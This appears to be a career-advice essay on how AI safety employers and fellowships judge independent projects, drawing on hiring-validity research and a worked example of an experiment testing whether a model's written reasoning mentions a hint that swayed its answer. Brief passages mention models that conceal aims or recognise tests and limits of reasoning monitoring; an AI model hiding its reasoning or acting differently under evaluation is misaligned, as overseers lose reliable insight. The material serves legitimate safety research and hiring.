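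Other psychologists think the correction went too far. Oh, Le and Roth argued that range restriction can matter in studies of existing employees too. Sackett and colleagues agreed that it can, but only when the employer had been very selective and had used a method very similar to the test, which they considered unusual. Their reply to the critics, *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, also supports adjusting whenever the necessary information is available. Bobko, Roth and colleagues continued the argument in *The need for "considered estimation" versus "conservative estimation"* (2025), so the exact ranking of methods is not settled. The dispute may not matter much for work samples, since an alternative correction that Sackett and colleagues tried raised the samples' validity only from 0.33 to 0.36.

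### How CVs compare

Years of education and years of experience, the easiest things to count on a CV, predict job performance poorly. Schmidt and Hunter give years of education a validity of 0.10, though this applies to people competing for the same job, who often have similar amounts of schooling. Experience is a better predictor early in a career. Among people with up to five years in a job, it had a correlation of 0.33 with supervisors' ratings. The correlation was weaker over longer careers because people had learned most of what they needed by then. Two years of relevant work on a newcomer's CV is therefore better evidence than the 0.07 in the table suggests.

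Schmidt and Hunter also report on two ways of scoring an applicant's background, and the contrast between them is more relevant to projects than anything in the table. The "point method" gives applicants a fixed number of points for each year of experience, each course and each training programme, however well they did in it. In the "behavioural consistency method", applicants describe the past achievements that best show they can do the job, and assessors score these against examples of stronger and weaker achievements. The point method has a validity of 0.11, compared with 0.45 for the behavioural consistency method.

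The achievements can come from school or community activities as well as paid work, so a project would qualify. This is probably the closest that older research comes to testing portfolios, but the assessors scored applicants' descriptions of their work rather than the work itself. Sackett and colleagues also left both methods out of their revision because they had too little information about them, so 0.45 may be too high, like other figures from 1998. Even a much lower figure would support looking at what people have done instead of counting their years and courses.

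### A project is not a standardised test

A work sample test gives everyone the same tasks, and experts in the occupation help design the scoring. If 50 applicants each repair the same faulty motor, most of the differences in the results come from the applicants. If they each do their own project instead, the results also depend on the topic, the computing budget, the time they had and how much help they got. A reviewer has no common scale for comparing a tidy replication with a messy attempt at a new question.

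Applicants also choose which projects to show. Suppose someone's experiments produce an impressive result one time in five. After five independent attempts, they have a 67% chance of at least one impressive result. A reviewer who sees only the best one might think that they usually do work of this quality. (Someone who tries five times does at least have persistence.)

Of the 54 studies that Roth and colleagues found, 53 also tested people who already had the job. Sackett and colleagues warn that work samples generally don't suit entry-level jobs in which people learn the skills after they start. A clumsy first project may therefore show only that someone has had little practice. Sackett and colleagues also note that people can improve on this kind of measure through study and practice more easily than they can change their general reasoning ability, so a rejected applicant has something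 to work on.

A self-chosen project can also show whether someone picks good questions, which a standard task can't do because the employer has already picked one. Standard tasks also tend to last a few hours, whereas a project can show how someone dealt with problems over several weeks. None of these studies measured the validity of independent projects, which could be higher or lower than 0.33. Work tests, such as the five-hour task for Anthropic and OpenAI's MATS stream, are much closer to what the psychologists studied.

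### How much should one project change an employer's mind?

Spence described hiring as a process in which employers start with one probability and revise it when they get new evidence. Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

Odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of suitable applicants who have the evidence, divided by the share of unsuitable applicants who have it.

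The rates in this example are invented. Suppose 6% of applicants are suitable, and that 40% of suitable applicants have a strong project, compared with 10% of the rest. The likelihood ratio is 40/10 = 4, so seeing a strong project raises the odds that an applicant is suitable from 6/94, or about 0.064, to about 0.255. The probability therefore rises from 6% to 0.255/1.255, or about 20%.

Here is the same calculation for 1,000 applicants:

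| | Strong project | No strong project | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Not suitable | 94 | 846 | 940 |
| Total | 118 | 882 | 1,000 |

A strong project raises an applicant's chance of being suitable from 6% to 20% (24 of 118). Most applicants with strong projects are still unsuitable because so few applicants were suitable to begin with. Lacking a strong project lowers the chance only to about 4% (36 of 882), and an employer who required one would reject 36 of the 60 suitable people. At these rates, a strong project is a good reason to interview someone, but it is not enough to justify hiring them without further tests and would be a bad requirement.

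The starting share of suitable applicants matters as much as the project. If an earlier screen had raised that share to 30%, the same project would raise an applicant's chance of being suitable to 63%.

The value of a project as evidence also depends on whether anybody reads it. Suppose a screener checks only whether a CV mentions a project, and that 70% of suitable applicants and 50% of the others mention one. The likelihood ratio is then 1.4, and a mention raises the probability that an applicant is suitable from 6% to only 8%. Most of the value in the first calculation came from a reviewer's ability to recognise a strong project. AI tools could also change these rates if they help unsuitable applicants produce work that looks strong.

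An employer can multiply the likelihood ratios for two pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent among suitable applicants and among unsuitable ones. They are often correlated. Roth and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between work samples and cognitive tests, and adding a work sample to a cognitive test raised validity by only 0.06. Someone who has already published a good machine learning paper probably gains less from a similar project than someone with no record.

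### What a project can show

A finished project shows initiative, because the person started and completed it without being required to. The commit history can show when they began, how regularly they worked and whether they finished in a rush.

A project can show how a candidate chooses problems. A good write-up explains why the question was worth asking and which approaches the candidate rejected. A project shows less of this if the question came from a published list of suggested projects, although picking well from a list is also a skill.

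A project's most detailed evidence is usually about execution. In the small study of a chatbot that abandons correct answers, for instance, a reviewer can check whether the code counts what the applicant says it counts and whether the data support the conclusion. If the write-up is the applicant's own work, it also shows whether they can explain a result to someone who didn't work on the project.

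One project is weak evidence of sustained interest, since people can do one just to get a job, but three related projects over a year are better evidence. It is less clear how much weight employers should give to interest. In Sackett and colleagues' figures, measures of people's work interests have an average validity of 0.24, which varies so much between studies that in some settings interests predict nothing.

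### What later stages have to test

Employers can learn almost nothing about teamwork from a project done alone. They can learn a little from a contribution to an open-source tool, because anyone can read how the applicant responded when a maintainer asked for changes. Otherwise they have to rely on references and interviews. In a structured interview, they can ask about a time the applicant disagreed with a colleague, and a referee who worked with the applicant can describe what happened from the other side. Schmidt and Hunter give reference checks a validity of 0.26, but the studies date from before American employers grew afraid of lawsuits and began confirming little more than job titles and dates. A form with specific questions, like the one MATS sends to referees, may get better answers.

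A self-chosen project also doesn't show whether someone can work under another person's direction. Many junior researchers spend their first year on a question somebody else chose, and some people who work brilliantly on their own ideas are miserable working on other people's. The work test is the first stage that checks this, because the employer sets the problem, format and deadline. A fellowship can also show how someone takes criticism from the same mentor every week, which a test of a few hours can't.

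Reliability differs from ability at one's best. Psychologists distinguish maximum performance, which people reach for a short time when they know someone is watching, from typical performance over a long period. Sackett and colleagues note that typical performance depends on effort as well as knowledge and skill. A project that someone polished for as long as they liked and published only because it worked is much closer to their maximum performance than to their typical performance.

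References give some evidence of reliability, and a trial period gives more. Schmidt and Hunter describe "job tryouts", in which an employer hires people with little screening, watches them for six to eight months and dismisses those who fall short. Tryouts have a validity of 0.44, but they are expensive, and supervisors often keep weak performers because they dislike firing people. A fellowship avoids part of this problem because it ends on a fixed date.

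Public work is especially poor evidence that someone can handle confidential matters, such as an unreleased model or an unfixed security flaw. It can count against an applicant who, for example, published a working attack on a widely used model without warning its developer. Positive evidence has to come from references who have trusted the applicant with private information. The employer can then give access gradually through a trial period or fellowship. Someone who has spent five years on secret or proprietary work may have an excellent record of discretion but nothing to put in a portfolio.

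## What projects do AI safety employers ask for?

Most AI safety employers ask for visible work, but they rarely ask specifically for an independent project. The kind of work they want depends on the job. A good replication might impress a team that runs experiments on language models but matter little to one hiring someone to secure its servers.

### What employers say

In 2025, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours surveyed leaders in AI safety. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reports that these leaders strongly urged applicants to publish their work. They suggested showing projects, writing posts and comments, making videos, and building useful things, including with AI. Their reason was that employers need to know that an applicant can do the job and is proactive, energetic and reasonable.

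Barnes does not report how many of the 38 gave this advice, and their answers covered all kinds of jobs. They found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. A technical project would not give an applicant any of these qualifications. The career review *Scaling organisations making AI go well* likewise reports that organisations in two talent surveys struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts.

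For *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot spoke to more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. BlueDot reports that they wanted people who could lead work independently and had a strong record, "whether through years of professional experience or a few impressive projects". BlueDot's *Should you do an AI safety research / engineering project?* reports that hiring managers in government, nonprofits and AI companies all describe an excellent project as one of the strongest hiring signals.

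Some organisations also publish their own advice. Anthropic wants applicants to put independent research, blog posts and open-source work at the top of their CVs. MATS tells applicants that its mentors look for commitment to AI safety, evidence of research ability, and the ability to learn quickly and produce meaningful results. They also look for outputs such as publications, blog posts and open-source projects. In *Careers at Apollo*, Apollo Research asks for a record of authorship that "speaks louder than credentials", such as shipped code or a program built from scratch.

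### How far to trust these statements

These are stated preferences, not records of whom anyone hired. An employer can recommend publishing even if it gives publications little weight when hiring, and a leader filling in a survey may remember one recruit with a brilliant blog more easily than five without one. A better test would count the projects done by an employer's last 50 hires and by a sample of the people it rejected, but none of these sources includes that comparison.

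The closest thing to evidence about real hiring decisions is a remark in a BlueDot project guide for software engineers. Its author had spoken to several hiring managers who made offers to candidates, or moved them through the hiring process faster, because of excellent projects. The guide doesn't name the managers, describe the projects, or mention how many candidates with excellent projects the same managers turned down.

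BlueDot has a stake in the answer too, because it runs courses and a "project sprint". Its post on the value of projects ends by inviting readers to the sprint, and its account of the interviews ends by promoting a course. Its claims may still be true. BlueDot talks to more employers than most applicants do, and it tells people with a strong portfolio to apply before doing another project. But it chose which managers to ask and which remarks to publish. Anthropic isn't promoting a course, so its advice is better evidence of what its own reviewers want.

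A more serious difficulty for newcomers is that the managers BlueDot interviewed wanted people who need little supervision. BlueDot gives the example of an engineer below team lead level who has shipped high-quality code at a demanding company and can help a junior colleague with a difficult bug. A first project done over a month of evenings is very little evidence of that kind of experience or skill.

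The employers MATS interviewed trusted experience of working with a candidate even more than publications. Some thought a three-month fellowship was too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Finishing a project alone is some evidence that a person can work independently, but the employer sees only the result, not how many mistakes a mentor would have had to prevent. A first project is therefore more likely to help someone get a fellowship or an interview than to satisfy an employer who wants an experienced researcher.

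Job advertisements are somewhat better evidence than general advice, because employers have to judge real applicants against them. Their standards vary widely, even within one organisation. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) advertised for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, closing in June 2026, to join a team that studies whether tests of AI models remain reliable. That advertisement required a record of relevant, high-quality work, which could include blog posts. UK AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, which closed in September, was for a team that attacks models' safeguards, and it listed peer-reviewed publications in leading machine learning conferences or journals. The institute described the list as examples of expertise, not requirements, but a newcomer with one blog post would still have looked weak against it.

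### Replications and evaluations

A replication shows that someone can carry out an experiment correctly, and an extension shows a little of how they choose the next one. These projects suit teams that want people to run experiments quickly on an established research plan. According to MATS's interviews, this kind of researcher is the most in demand. Redwood Research's mentors ask on MATS's *Redwood Research* page for people who are fast at empirical machine learning and strong at quantitative reasoning. In *Research Engineer / Scientist*, a 2026 advertisement for its alignment team, Anthropic asks for significant engineering experience and some experience of contributing to empirical AI research. A replication could help with the research experience, but it does not replace the engineering experience.

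BlueDot suggests reproducing one interesting finding and adding one small change, which takes about 20 hours if the original code is available. An applicant who only reruns that code and gets the published number has mostly shown that the code works. In the owl experiment described earlier, the applicant could also test whether the student model still prefers owls after further training on ordinary text. BlueDot also warns against insisting on a wholly original contribution, because good judgement about research takes months to develop.

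Building an evaluation shows whether someone can turn a vague worry about a model into a measurement. UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research all hire people to do this. In its advertisement for a *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)*, who would work on models that conceal their real aims, Apollo suggests preparing for interviews by building evaluations in Inspect. It also welcomes self-taught candidates, and applicants can include links to work samples. An evaluation project can therefore strengthen an application and serve as interview practice.

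Weak evaluations often consist of a score that nobody has checked against the model's answers. Suppose an applicant's code counts 60 reversals in 200 conversations with a chatbot, but in 15 of them the chatbot only says "I see your point" before repeating its original answer. The true rate is 22.5%, not 30%, and an applicant who had read all 200 conversations would have caught the error. METR warns in its late 2025 advertisement for a *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* that its researchers read many transcripts of AI agents at work.

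Another problem is that some models recognise when they are being tested. UK AISI's team studies this directly, and Apollo wants new kinds of evaluation that still work on such models. If a project's prompts look like test questions, the results may show only how the model behaves during tests.

### Interpretability experiments

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. An interpretability project can show mathematical ability and patience with messy data, but fewer employers want this work than its popularity among newcomers might suggest. Apollo states in its advertisement that the team is not hiring for interpretability. UK AISI's reliability team considers interpretability experience useful but doesn't expect every candidate to have it.

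For its *Research Scientist, Interpretability* role, Anthropic asks for a strong record of scientific research in any field and some interpretability work. An independent project could supply the interpretability work for a physicist with several papers, but a recent graduate with the same project would still lack the research record. The team also likes people who write up their results even when they find nothing, so a careful failed experiment is worth publishing.

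These projects tend to disappoint when they present an attractive picture of a model's internal activity but don't test what that activity does. If part of a model seems to represent owls, the applicant should change that part and check whether the model's answers about owls change too. Anthropic's fellows released a tracing method that allows this kind of test on supported models, so newcomers don't have to build everything from scratch.

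### Research tools and open-source work

Tools and code contributions show whether other people can rely on someone's engineering. Apollo's 2025 advertisement, *Evals Software Engineer*, listed several ways to demonstrate the necessary skill, including having written or maintained a popular open-source tool and having at least five years of professional experience. UK AISI's reliability team lists strong open-source contributions as a useful extra for research engineers, and Anthropic does the same for its safety fellows.

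Very few newcomers have written a popular tool, so BlueDot's more realistic suggestion is to fix two to five beginner-level problems in an existing safety tool. One of its examples is Anthony Duong, who spent a few weekends submitting changes to TransformerLens, a library for interpretability research. BlueDot also suggests choosing a paper whose code is hard to run, repairing the code and writing clear instructions for the next person. A reader of the guide pointed out that finding a suitable paper could take up much of the time, since the code has to be broken enough to need repair but still fixable.

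Tools often disappoint because nobody except the author has used them, and small fixes can be too trivial to show much about the applicant. Apollo asks on its careers page for production-grade engineering "rather than academic scripting", which means code that runs reliably as part of a larger system. Some employers also set requirements that no project can meet. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires three years of experience in software development, machine learning engineering or research, as well as experience working with research teams.

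### Security work

AI companies want security skills more often than most career advice suggests. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analysed three years of listings on the 80,000 Hours job board. Of the 645 listings from AI companies, 49% were tagged for information security, 39% for software engineering and 37% for research. Among the 440 listings from nonprofits, research was the most common tag, at 47%. The board's staff chose the listings and the tags, so these figures are only a rough guide to demand. The security tag also covers protecting a company's own systems, which is very different from studying how to attack a model.

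A security project shows that someone can find a real weakness and prove it exists. For its security fellowship, Anthropic lists reported vulnerabilities, bug bounties (rewards companies pay outsiders for finding flaws), and contributions to security-related open-source software. Anthropic also values willingness to do the "dirty work" behind good results. For a security research post, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counts technical reports and open-source tools as well as publications.

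A typical weak project is a collection of prompts that each tricked a chatbot once. A reviewer would want to know how often each prompt works, on which models, and why. The applicant should also report any serious weakness privately before publishing it.

### Written analysis

A written analysis can show whether someone reasons carefully and notices weak arguments. METR advertises for people who can understand and criticise a research proposal, and UK AISI wants scientists who can find flaws in claims that a system is safe. An applicant could practise both skills by taking one published safety claim, listing what must be true for it to hold, and checking the weakest assumption.

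The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is open to people with no research record and suggests they look at its recent research to judge whether they could contribute. Its work resembles pure mathematics and theoretical computer science, so a short proof or counterexample would be a more suitable project than an essay.

Many essays disappoint because they summarise what other people think. *Tips for cracking the AI safety technical interview*, by Yong and Joseph, describes a similar failing in interviews, where weak candidates recite correct concepts without showing their own thinking. Writing is also a poor sample of the work in many jobs. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) doubts that most people should spend their time writing publicly. Ben West, who was hiring generalists, agreed in a comment and said he would rather tell applicants to "clearly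 demonstrate success in the thing you are trying to get hired for", which usually isn't writing.

### What different MATS streams valued

MATS's selection data shows how much employers' preferences can differ within one field. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups the empirical streams from summer 2026 by research area. For each group, it estimates how the ratings behind an applicant's composite score were related to being ranked by at least one of the group's streams.

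The table shows how many times higher an applicant's odds of being ranked were when one rating was one standard deviation higher and the others were the same. A figure of 1 means no difference. If the ratings follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the average is ahead of about 84% of people.

| Rating | Interpretability | Dangerous capabilities | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
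| Research skills × relevance | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Machine learning engineering | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Software engineering | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Soft skills | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Streams in the middle column test whether models can do dangerous things, such as helping to make weapons. Those in the right column look for ways to supervise models and limit the harm they could do.

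Mathematics made by far the largest difference. A mathematics rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a rise from 7% to about 19% in an applicant's chance of being ranked by an interpretability stream. For a dangerous-capabilities stream, the corresponding figure was about 6%. Control and oversight streams seemed to favour software engineering and soft skills instead.

The smaller differences may be due to chance, since streams ranked only 41 to 60 applicants in each group and the table in the analysis has no margins of error. For example, mentors who test dangerous capabilities seem unlikely to actually dislike soft skills. The analysis also reports that control streams weighted mathematics strongly negatively, but its estimate is slightly positive.

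Individual streams may differ even more than the groups. In MATS's data, Stephen Casper's ranking followed machine learning engineering most closely, while Mary Phuong's followed mathematics, though each ranked only six people.

No single portfolio will suit all these reviewers. An interpretability project with a careful derivation could be ideal for one stream, while a control stream might prefer a less original project with more reliable code. An applicant to both could show one project of each kind, or present the same project differently in each answer.

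### Sending work to one organisation

Some applicants do unrequested work for a particular employer. They find out what the organisation needs, often by talking to someone there, then do a small part of that work and send it with their application. This probably works best at small organisations, which often hire for one specific need and have fewer applications to read. The evidence that this approach works is anecdotal.

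At a large company, an applicant's project may never reach the right person. Google DeepMind's safety team asks people not to email its members individually, because they get too many messages to answer. It prefers that applicants include a short note with their CV, with one paragraph on why they would be a good fit and another on why they want to join. Someone on the team reads these notes, so an applicant could mention a relevant project there.

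Unsolicited work also doesn't replace an employer's own tests. On an older careers page, METR invited people to try a bounty, a task with a reward, and said it might consider those who did especially well for a full-time job. METR's current *Careers* page describes a process that can include a coding screen, paid work tests and a paid in-person trial of about two days. Applicants may want to ask whether an organisation offers a paid test before they build anything for free.

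Applicants can also easily do too much unpaid work. Marais, a freelance web designer, volunteered on substantial website projects for two AI safety organisations. After about six months of trying to enter the field, she had promising leads but no confirmed contract. A programmer can more safely fix a listed problem in a tool the organisation maintains, because the maintainers have already asked for help with it and other users benefit even if no job follows.

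## How do reviewers judge a project?

Few employers explain how they judge a project. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, does so at length because applicants to his MATS stream submit a short piece of research instead of answering a set of questions. He has worked with about 60 fellows, according to his stream's page (MATS, *Neel Nanda*), so he has seen a lot of research by beginners. But his criteria are those of one reviewer in one research area.

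### When the project is the application

In August 2025, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. They could take up to two more hours to write an executive summary, and general learning beforehand did not count towards the limit. MATS calls the task a work test, but most work tests do not let applicants choose the problem. Applicants who publish the result can also show it to other employers as an independent project. Nanda said in a 2024 comment on *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* that his admissions depended heavily on this task and involved no interviews.

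About 32 applicants then entered a paid five-week online trial. They spent three weeks part-time on reading, talks and projects lasting a few days, then two weeks full-time on a research sprint in pairs. Nanda chose about eight of them for 12 weeks of research in Berkeley, based largely on their sprints. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gives the same numbers for the following round, which closed on 23 December 2025.

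Only about a quarter of the people in the trial go on to the research phase, but some of the others benefit. In MATS's eighth cohort, five of them found another MATS mentor through the trial, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. MATS told summer 2026 applicants that Arthur Conmy, who works with Nanda at Google DeepMind, would interview people from the sprint whom Nanda could not take.

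Nanda says he chose this demanding format to find the best applicants rather than those who look good on paper. Five of his eight fellows in the eighth cohort had little interpretability experience, and his past fellows include undergraduates with none.

Nanda also describes his own assessments as very noisy. His guide for newcomers, *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (Nanda, 2025), mentions an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which found that an independent committee would have rejected half of the papers the conference had chosen to highlight. Those were finished papers judged by specialists, and there is little reason to expect more agreement about 12-hour projects, so one rejection is weak evidence that a project was bad.

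### What Nanda looks for

Ideally, Nanda learns something new from an application, so the question has to interest him. He now doubts that anyone will fully reverse-engineer a model, and prefers to study its broad patterns of behaviour or to use interpretability for something practical. A newcomer who learns the field from old papers can easily choose a question that no longer interests Nanda. For example, many papers have applied sparse autoencoders, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into simpler parts, to different tasks. Nanda thinks that trying the tool on another task usually isn't enough reason for a project. He would rather see someone investigate a puzzling behaviour and use the tool if it helps.

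This criterion partly favors people who happen to share the reviewer's taste. Nanda admits this in MATS's *AI Interpretability*, a page from an earlier round, but advises applicants not to guess what he likes. He also publishes a long list of problems he would like people to work on. Lee Sharkey, another mentor on the MATS page, predicts that proposing an original project will, on average, make no difference to an applicant's chances. He is most excited by people who can find good research directions, but he expects most applicants to be worse than he is at finding ones that interest him. A beginner therefore loses little by choosing a problem from a mentor's list.

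Nanda also wants applicants to form a hypothesis and collect evidence for and against it. Suppose an applicant thinks that a certain pattern of activity inside a model represents sarcasm. Ten sarcastic sentences that produce the pattern are evidence for this. The applicant should also look for sarcastic sentences that don't produce it and sincere ones that do, because the pattern might represent exclamation marks instead. In MATS's *AI Interpretability*, Nanda says it is also perfectly fine to try many things first and interpret the results afterwards. An applicant who does this should then test the interpretation on new examples, because the examples that suggested it will fit it anyway.

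Nanda seems to value applicants' scepticism about their own results as much as anything else. He much prefers a small claim with rigorous support to a fascinating one made with too much confidence. Applicants can show scepticism by discussing the limits of their evidence and what else might explain it. He also thinks well of people who publish careful negative results, and poorly of people who exaggerate their results. He is sceptical of his own work too, and says he is sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the past year or two is substantially false.

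For this task, technical skill mostly means getting experiments to work. Nanda thinks newcomers often read and plan too much when they should be writing code and trying things on a model. He advises starting with the obvious method, because a complicated one can waste time without working any better. He has accepted people with weak mathematics. But he warns that most companies expect much stronger engineering than newcomers need for independent research, because their employees share a large codebase with hundreds of colleagues. Code that is good enough for his task might not impress a company hiring a research engineer.

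The last criterion is clear writing. Nanda tells applicants not to rush the write-up, and the extra two hours are for the summary. He thinks readers remember only a few sentences of a paper, so he recommends building it around one to three claims, with evidence for each and a reason to care. He also advises spending far more time per word on the opening than on the rest, because many people read nothing else.

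On the older page, Nanda is open both to people who are reasonably good at all of this and to people who are outstanding at one part of it. He gives little weight to enthusiasm because it is easy to fake.

Other mentors look for different qualities. Sharkey's list includes conscientiousness, by which he means whether someone will bring a project to "a completed-enough state". An independent project that someone has maintained for six months shows much more about this than a 12-hour task does.

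### Why earlier work has to be better

Applicants can send Nanda interpretability work they have already done, but he holds it to a higher standard. This is reasonable because a time limit makes applicants easier to compare. Suppose two people send equally good studies, one done in 14 hours and the other in four months. The first person is probably the more promising researcher, but a reviewer who saw only the studies would rate them the same. Someone with four months can also abandon three failed ideas and submit the fourth, or get a supervisor to correct the design.

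The time limit does not make applicants fully comparable. One might have studied for 300 hours beforehand and another for ten, although Nanda says he tries to allow for differences in prior knowledge. Someone who uses the full 20 hours has two-thirds more time than someone who stops at 12. Applicants presumably work at home and track their own hours, so the limit also depends on their honesty.

A short time limit favours people who make quick decisions. A slower researcher might look worse after 12 hours but do better work over a year. This matters less to Nanda, who can watch people for five weeks before making his main choice, than it would to an employer who made a permanent offer based on one weekend's work.

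For jobs, a longer public record may therefore be better evidence. Nanda describes hiring as an uncertain bet in which every applicant tries to look like a perfect fit, so managers must rely on evidence that is hard to fake. He thinks good public research is the best such evidence. If the research is good enough, interviewers may only need to check for warning signs and confirm that the applicant can code and run experiments.

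### Astra and BlueDot

The Astra fellowship uses a shorter test and chooses the topic for applicants. According to someone accepted to its empirical track, applicants had five hours to form hypotheses about the topic, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation.

A shared topic makes the results easier to compare, but it does not test whether applicants can find a good problem themselves. Bad luck also matters more in a short test. A software fault that takes two hours to fix uses up 40% of Astra's five hours, but only 17% of a 12-hour project.

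A Google DeepMind researcher also interviewed the same applicant and asked about a research proposal in the application. The applicant had not thought about the proposal for some time and answered badly, but was accepted anyway. Reviewers may come back to a piece of work weeks after they first read it, so applicants should reread their work before an interview.

The standardised assessments that MATS used for winter 2027 split up research taste and technical implementation, which Nanda's task tests together.

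At the end of BlueDot's five-unit course, *Technical AI Safety Project*, participants submit a demonstration for evaluation against set criteria. The earlier units suggest what a good submission involves. Participants narrow the project down, work out what needs to be true, decide what to test first and revise their plans based on the results. A whole unit then covers writing and sharing the work.

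Following these steps would produce much of what Nanda asks for. But BlueDot can pass everyone who meets its course's standard, while Nanda has only about 32 places in his trial. He could still turn down someone whose project satisfies BlueDot if enough other applicants submit better ones.

### A worked example

An applicant might want to know whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint the model used. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers hope to catch bad behaviour by reading it. This monitoring is less reliable if the reasoning leaves out something that changed the answer. The topic suits Nanda's stream because MATS lists reading a model's written reasoning, and carefully intervening on it, among his methods.

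Researchers have already published experiments of this kind, so the applicant says at the start that she is repeating a known design and adding one test. Nanda considers deliberate replication completely reasonable, but he objects when people repeat earlier work because they didn't check whether it existed.

She chooses a small open model and 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. She asks each question once without a hint, then again with a hint toward a wrong option that the model did not choose, such as "A professor told me that the answer is C." She hints only at wrong options because a hint at the right one might prompt the model to work out the correct answer.

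Before she counts anything, she reads 20 of the outputs. In three of them, the model reached its length limit before giving an answer, so she raises the limit and starts again. Otherwise she might have counted unfinished outputs as refusals to follow the hint.

With the hint, the model switches to the suggested option on 62 of the 200 questions. She searches the reasoning in those 62 cases for the word "professor" and finds it in 17. She then reads all 62 and finds five more that refer to the hint in other words, such as "the suggested answer". In total, the reasoning refers to the hint in 22 of the 62 cases, or 35%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 48%.

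Models often give different answers to the same question, so the hint may not have caused all 62 switches. To check, she runs the 200 questions again without the hint. Nineteen answers change, six of them to the option the hint would have suggested. So about six of the 62 switches would probably have happened anyway.

She can't tell which six. If the model mentioned the hint in none of them, it mentioned the hint in 22 of the 56 switches that the hint caused, or 39%, with an interval of about 28% to 52%. The top of the interval is now above half, so she can't be confident that the model leaves out the hint more often than not, which she might have claimed without the second run.

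The model may also have chosen C just because it saw the letter one more time, without relying on the professor's opinion. If so, it followed no advice that its reasoning should have mentioned. She tests this by replacing the hint with "Option C is printed in blue", which names the option without recommending it.

| What she added to the question | Answers that changed to the chosen option, out of 200 |
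|---|---|
| A hint recommending the option | 62 |
| Nothing (second run) | 6 |
| A sentence naming the option without recommending it | 9 |

Nine is close to six, so naming the option explains few of the switches.

She adds her own experiment, which changes the model's reasoning in the 22 cases where it mentions the hint. She deletes the sentence that mentions the hint, has the model write a different one, and lets it continue to an answer. Nanda describes this technique as one of the more interesting ways to study models that reason in writing. The model still chooses the suggested option in 15 of the 22 cases. This suggests that the hint can often affect the answer whether or not the model mentions it, though the sample is small.

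All this could fit into 12 hours. She might spend an hour choosing the question and checking earlier work, three hours writing code and reading the first outputs, two on the main runs, three reading the 62 cases, and three on the intervention. Nanda suggests changing approach after two hours without learning anything, so she would have given up on the intervention if it had produced only gibberish in its first two hours.

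Her summary might read:

> When a hint changed this model's answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint in 22 of 62 cases (35%, 95% interval 25% to 48%). About six of the 62 changes would probably have happened without the hint, and excluding them could raise the figure to 39% (28% to 52%). Naming an option without recommending it had little effect. The model still chose the suggested option in 15 of the 22 cases after the sentence mentioning the hint was removed. Apart from this last test, the design repeats earlier work. The study covers one small model and one kind of hint, and one person labelled all the cases. The results do not show that the model was trying to hide anything.

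A reviewer would know what she did and how much of it to believe, but could still find the project unexciting because the question has been studied often and the most original result is based on 22 cases. They might also want a second person to label some of the reasoning, because it is not always obvious whether a vague phrase refers to the hint.

### The same data in a weak write-up

Now suppose she had written this instead:

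> State-of-the-art AI models hide the real reasons for their answers. In tests on 200 questions, the model followed misleading hints 31% of the time and concealed this in 65% of cases. In one example, it wrote three paragraphs about geology to justify an answer it had copied from the hint. This proves that companies cannot keep AI safe by reading its reasoning.

Both percentages are correct, since 62 is 31% of 200 and the 40 cases in which the model did not mention the hint are 65% of the 62. A reviewer would still have many objections.

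The words "hide" and "concealed" imply that the model meant to mislead. The experiment shows only that its reasoning did not mention the hint. A model's written reasoning is not a complete record of how it reached an answer, so it can leave something out without the model intending to deceive.

The first sentence is about state-of-the-art models in general, but she tested one small model. Readers could also easily misread "65% of cases" as 130 of the 200 questions, when it means 40 of 62. Without the total of 62 or a confidence interval, they cannot tell how uncertain the figure is.

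The geology example may be real, but the reviewer doesn't know how she chose it. If it was the most dramatic of the 40, the others may look different. She could also show three cases chosen at random, or publish all 62 so the reviewer can check her labels.

The conclusion about safety is much too strong. Monitoring might work better for harmful plans that take many steps than for a hint about a quiz question. Even a 35% chance of a mention can be useful if there are many opportunities to catch one. If a model used such hints ten times and each mention were independent, someone reading all the reasoning would see at least one mention about 99% of the time. But a model may leave out the same kind of thing every time, so 99% is too optimistic, and the experiment doesn't show whether monitoring would catch such plans.

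The most serious problem is that the write-up leaves out the second run without the hint. She had the result, and it weakened her claim. A reviewer who found it in her code would wonder what else she had left out. Even without looking at the code, a reviewer would ask how many answers change without a hint, and the write-up doesn't include that number.

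## Do projects and other screening signals predict good work?

A signal can predict whether a programme selects someone, whether that person does good work afterwards, or both. The two are easy to confuse because any signal that reviewers trust will predict selection, even if it doesn't predict good work.

No published study appears to isolate the effect of independent projects in AI safety hiring, or to compare how applicants with and without them later perform at work. The closest evidence is the unsigned analysis of MATS data, which covers other signals, and research on how employers treat software developers' public code.

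### The coding test

Applicants to three MATS cohorts before summer 2026 took the same CodeSignal coding test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with admission decisions and with the ratings that mentors later gave to the people admitted. Mentors rated each fellow's skill in the research area, execution of research, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to its goals, and the analysis averages the four ratings.

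| Cohort | Applicants with a score | Admitted | AUC for admission | Fellows with a score and a rating | Correlation with rating |
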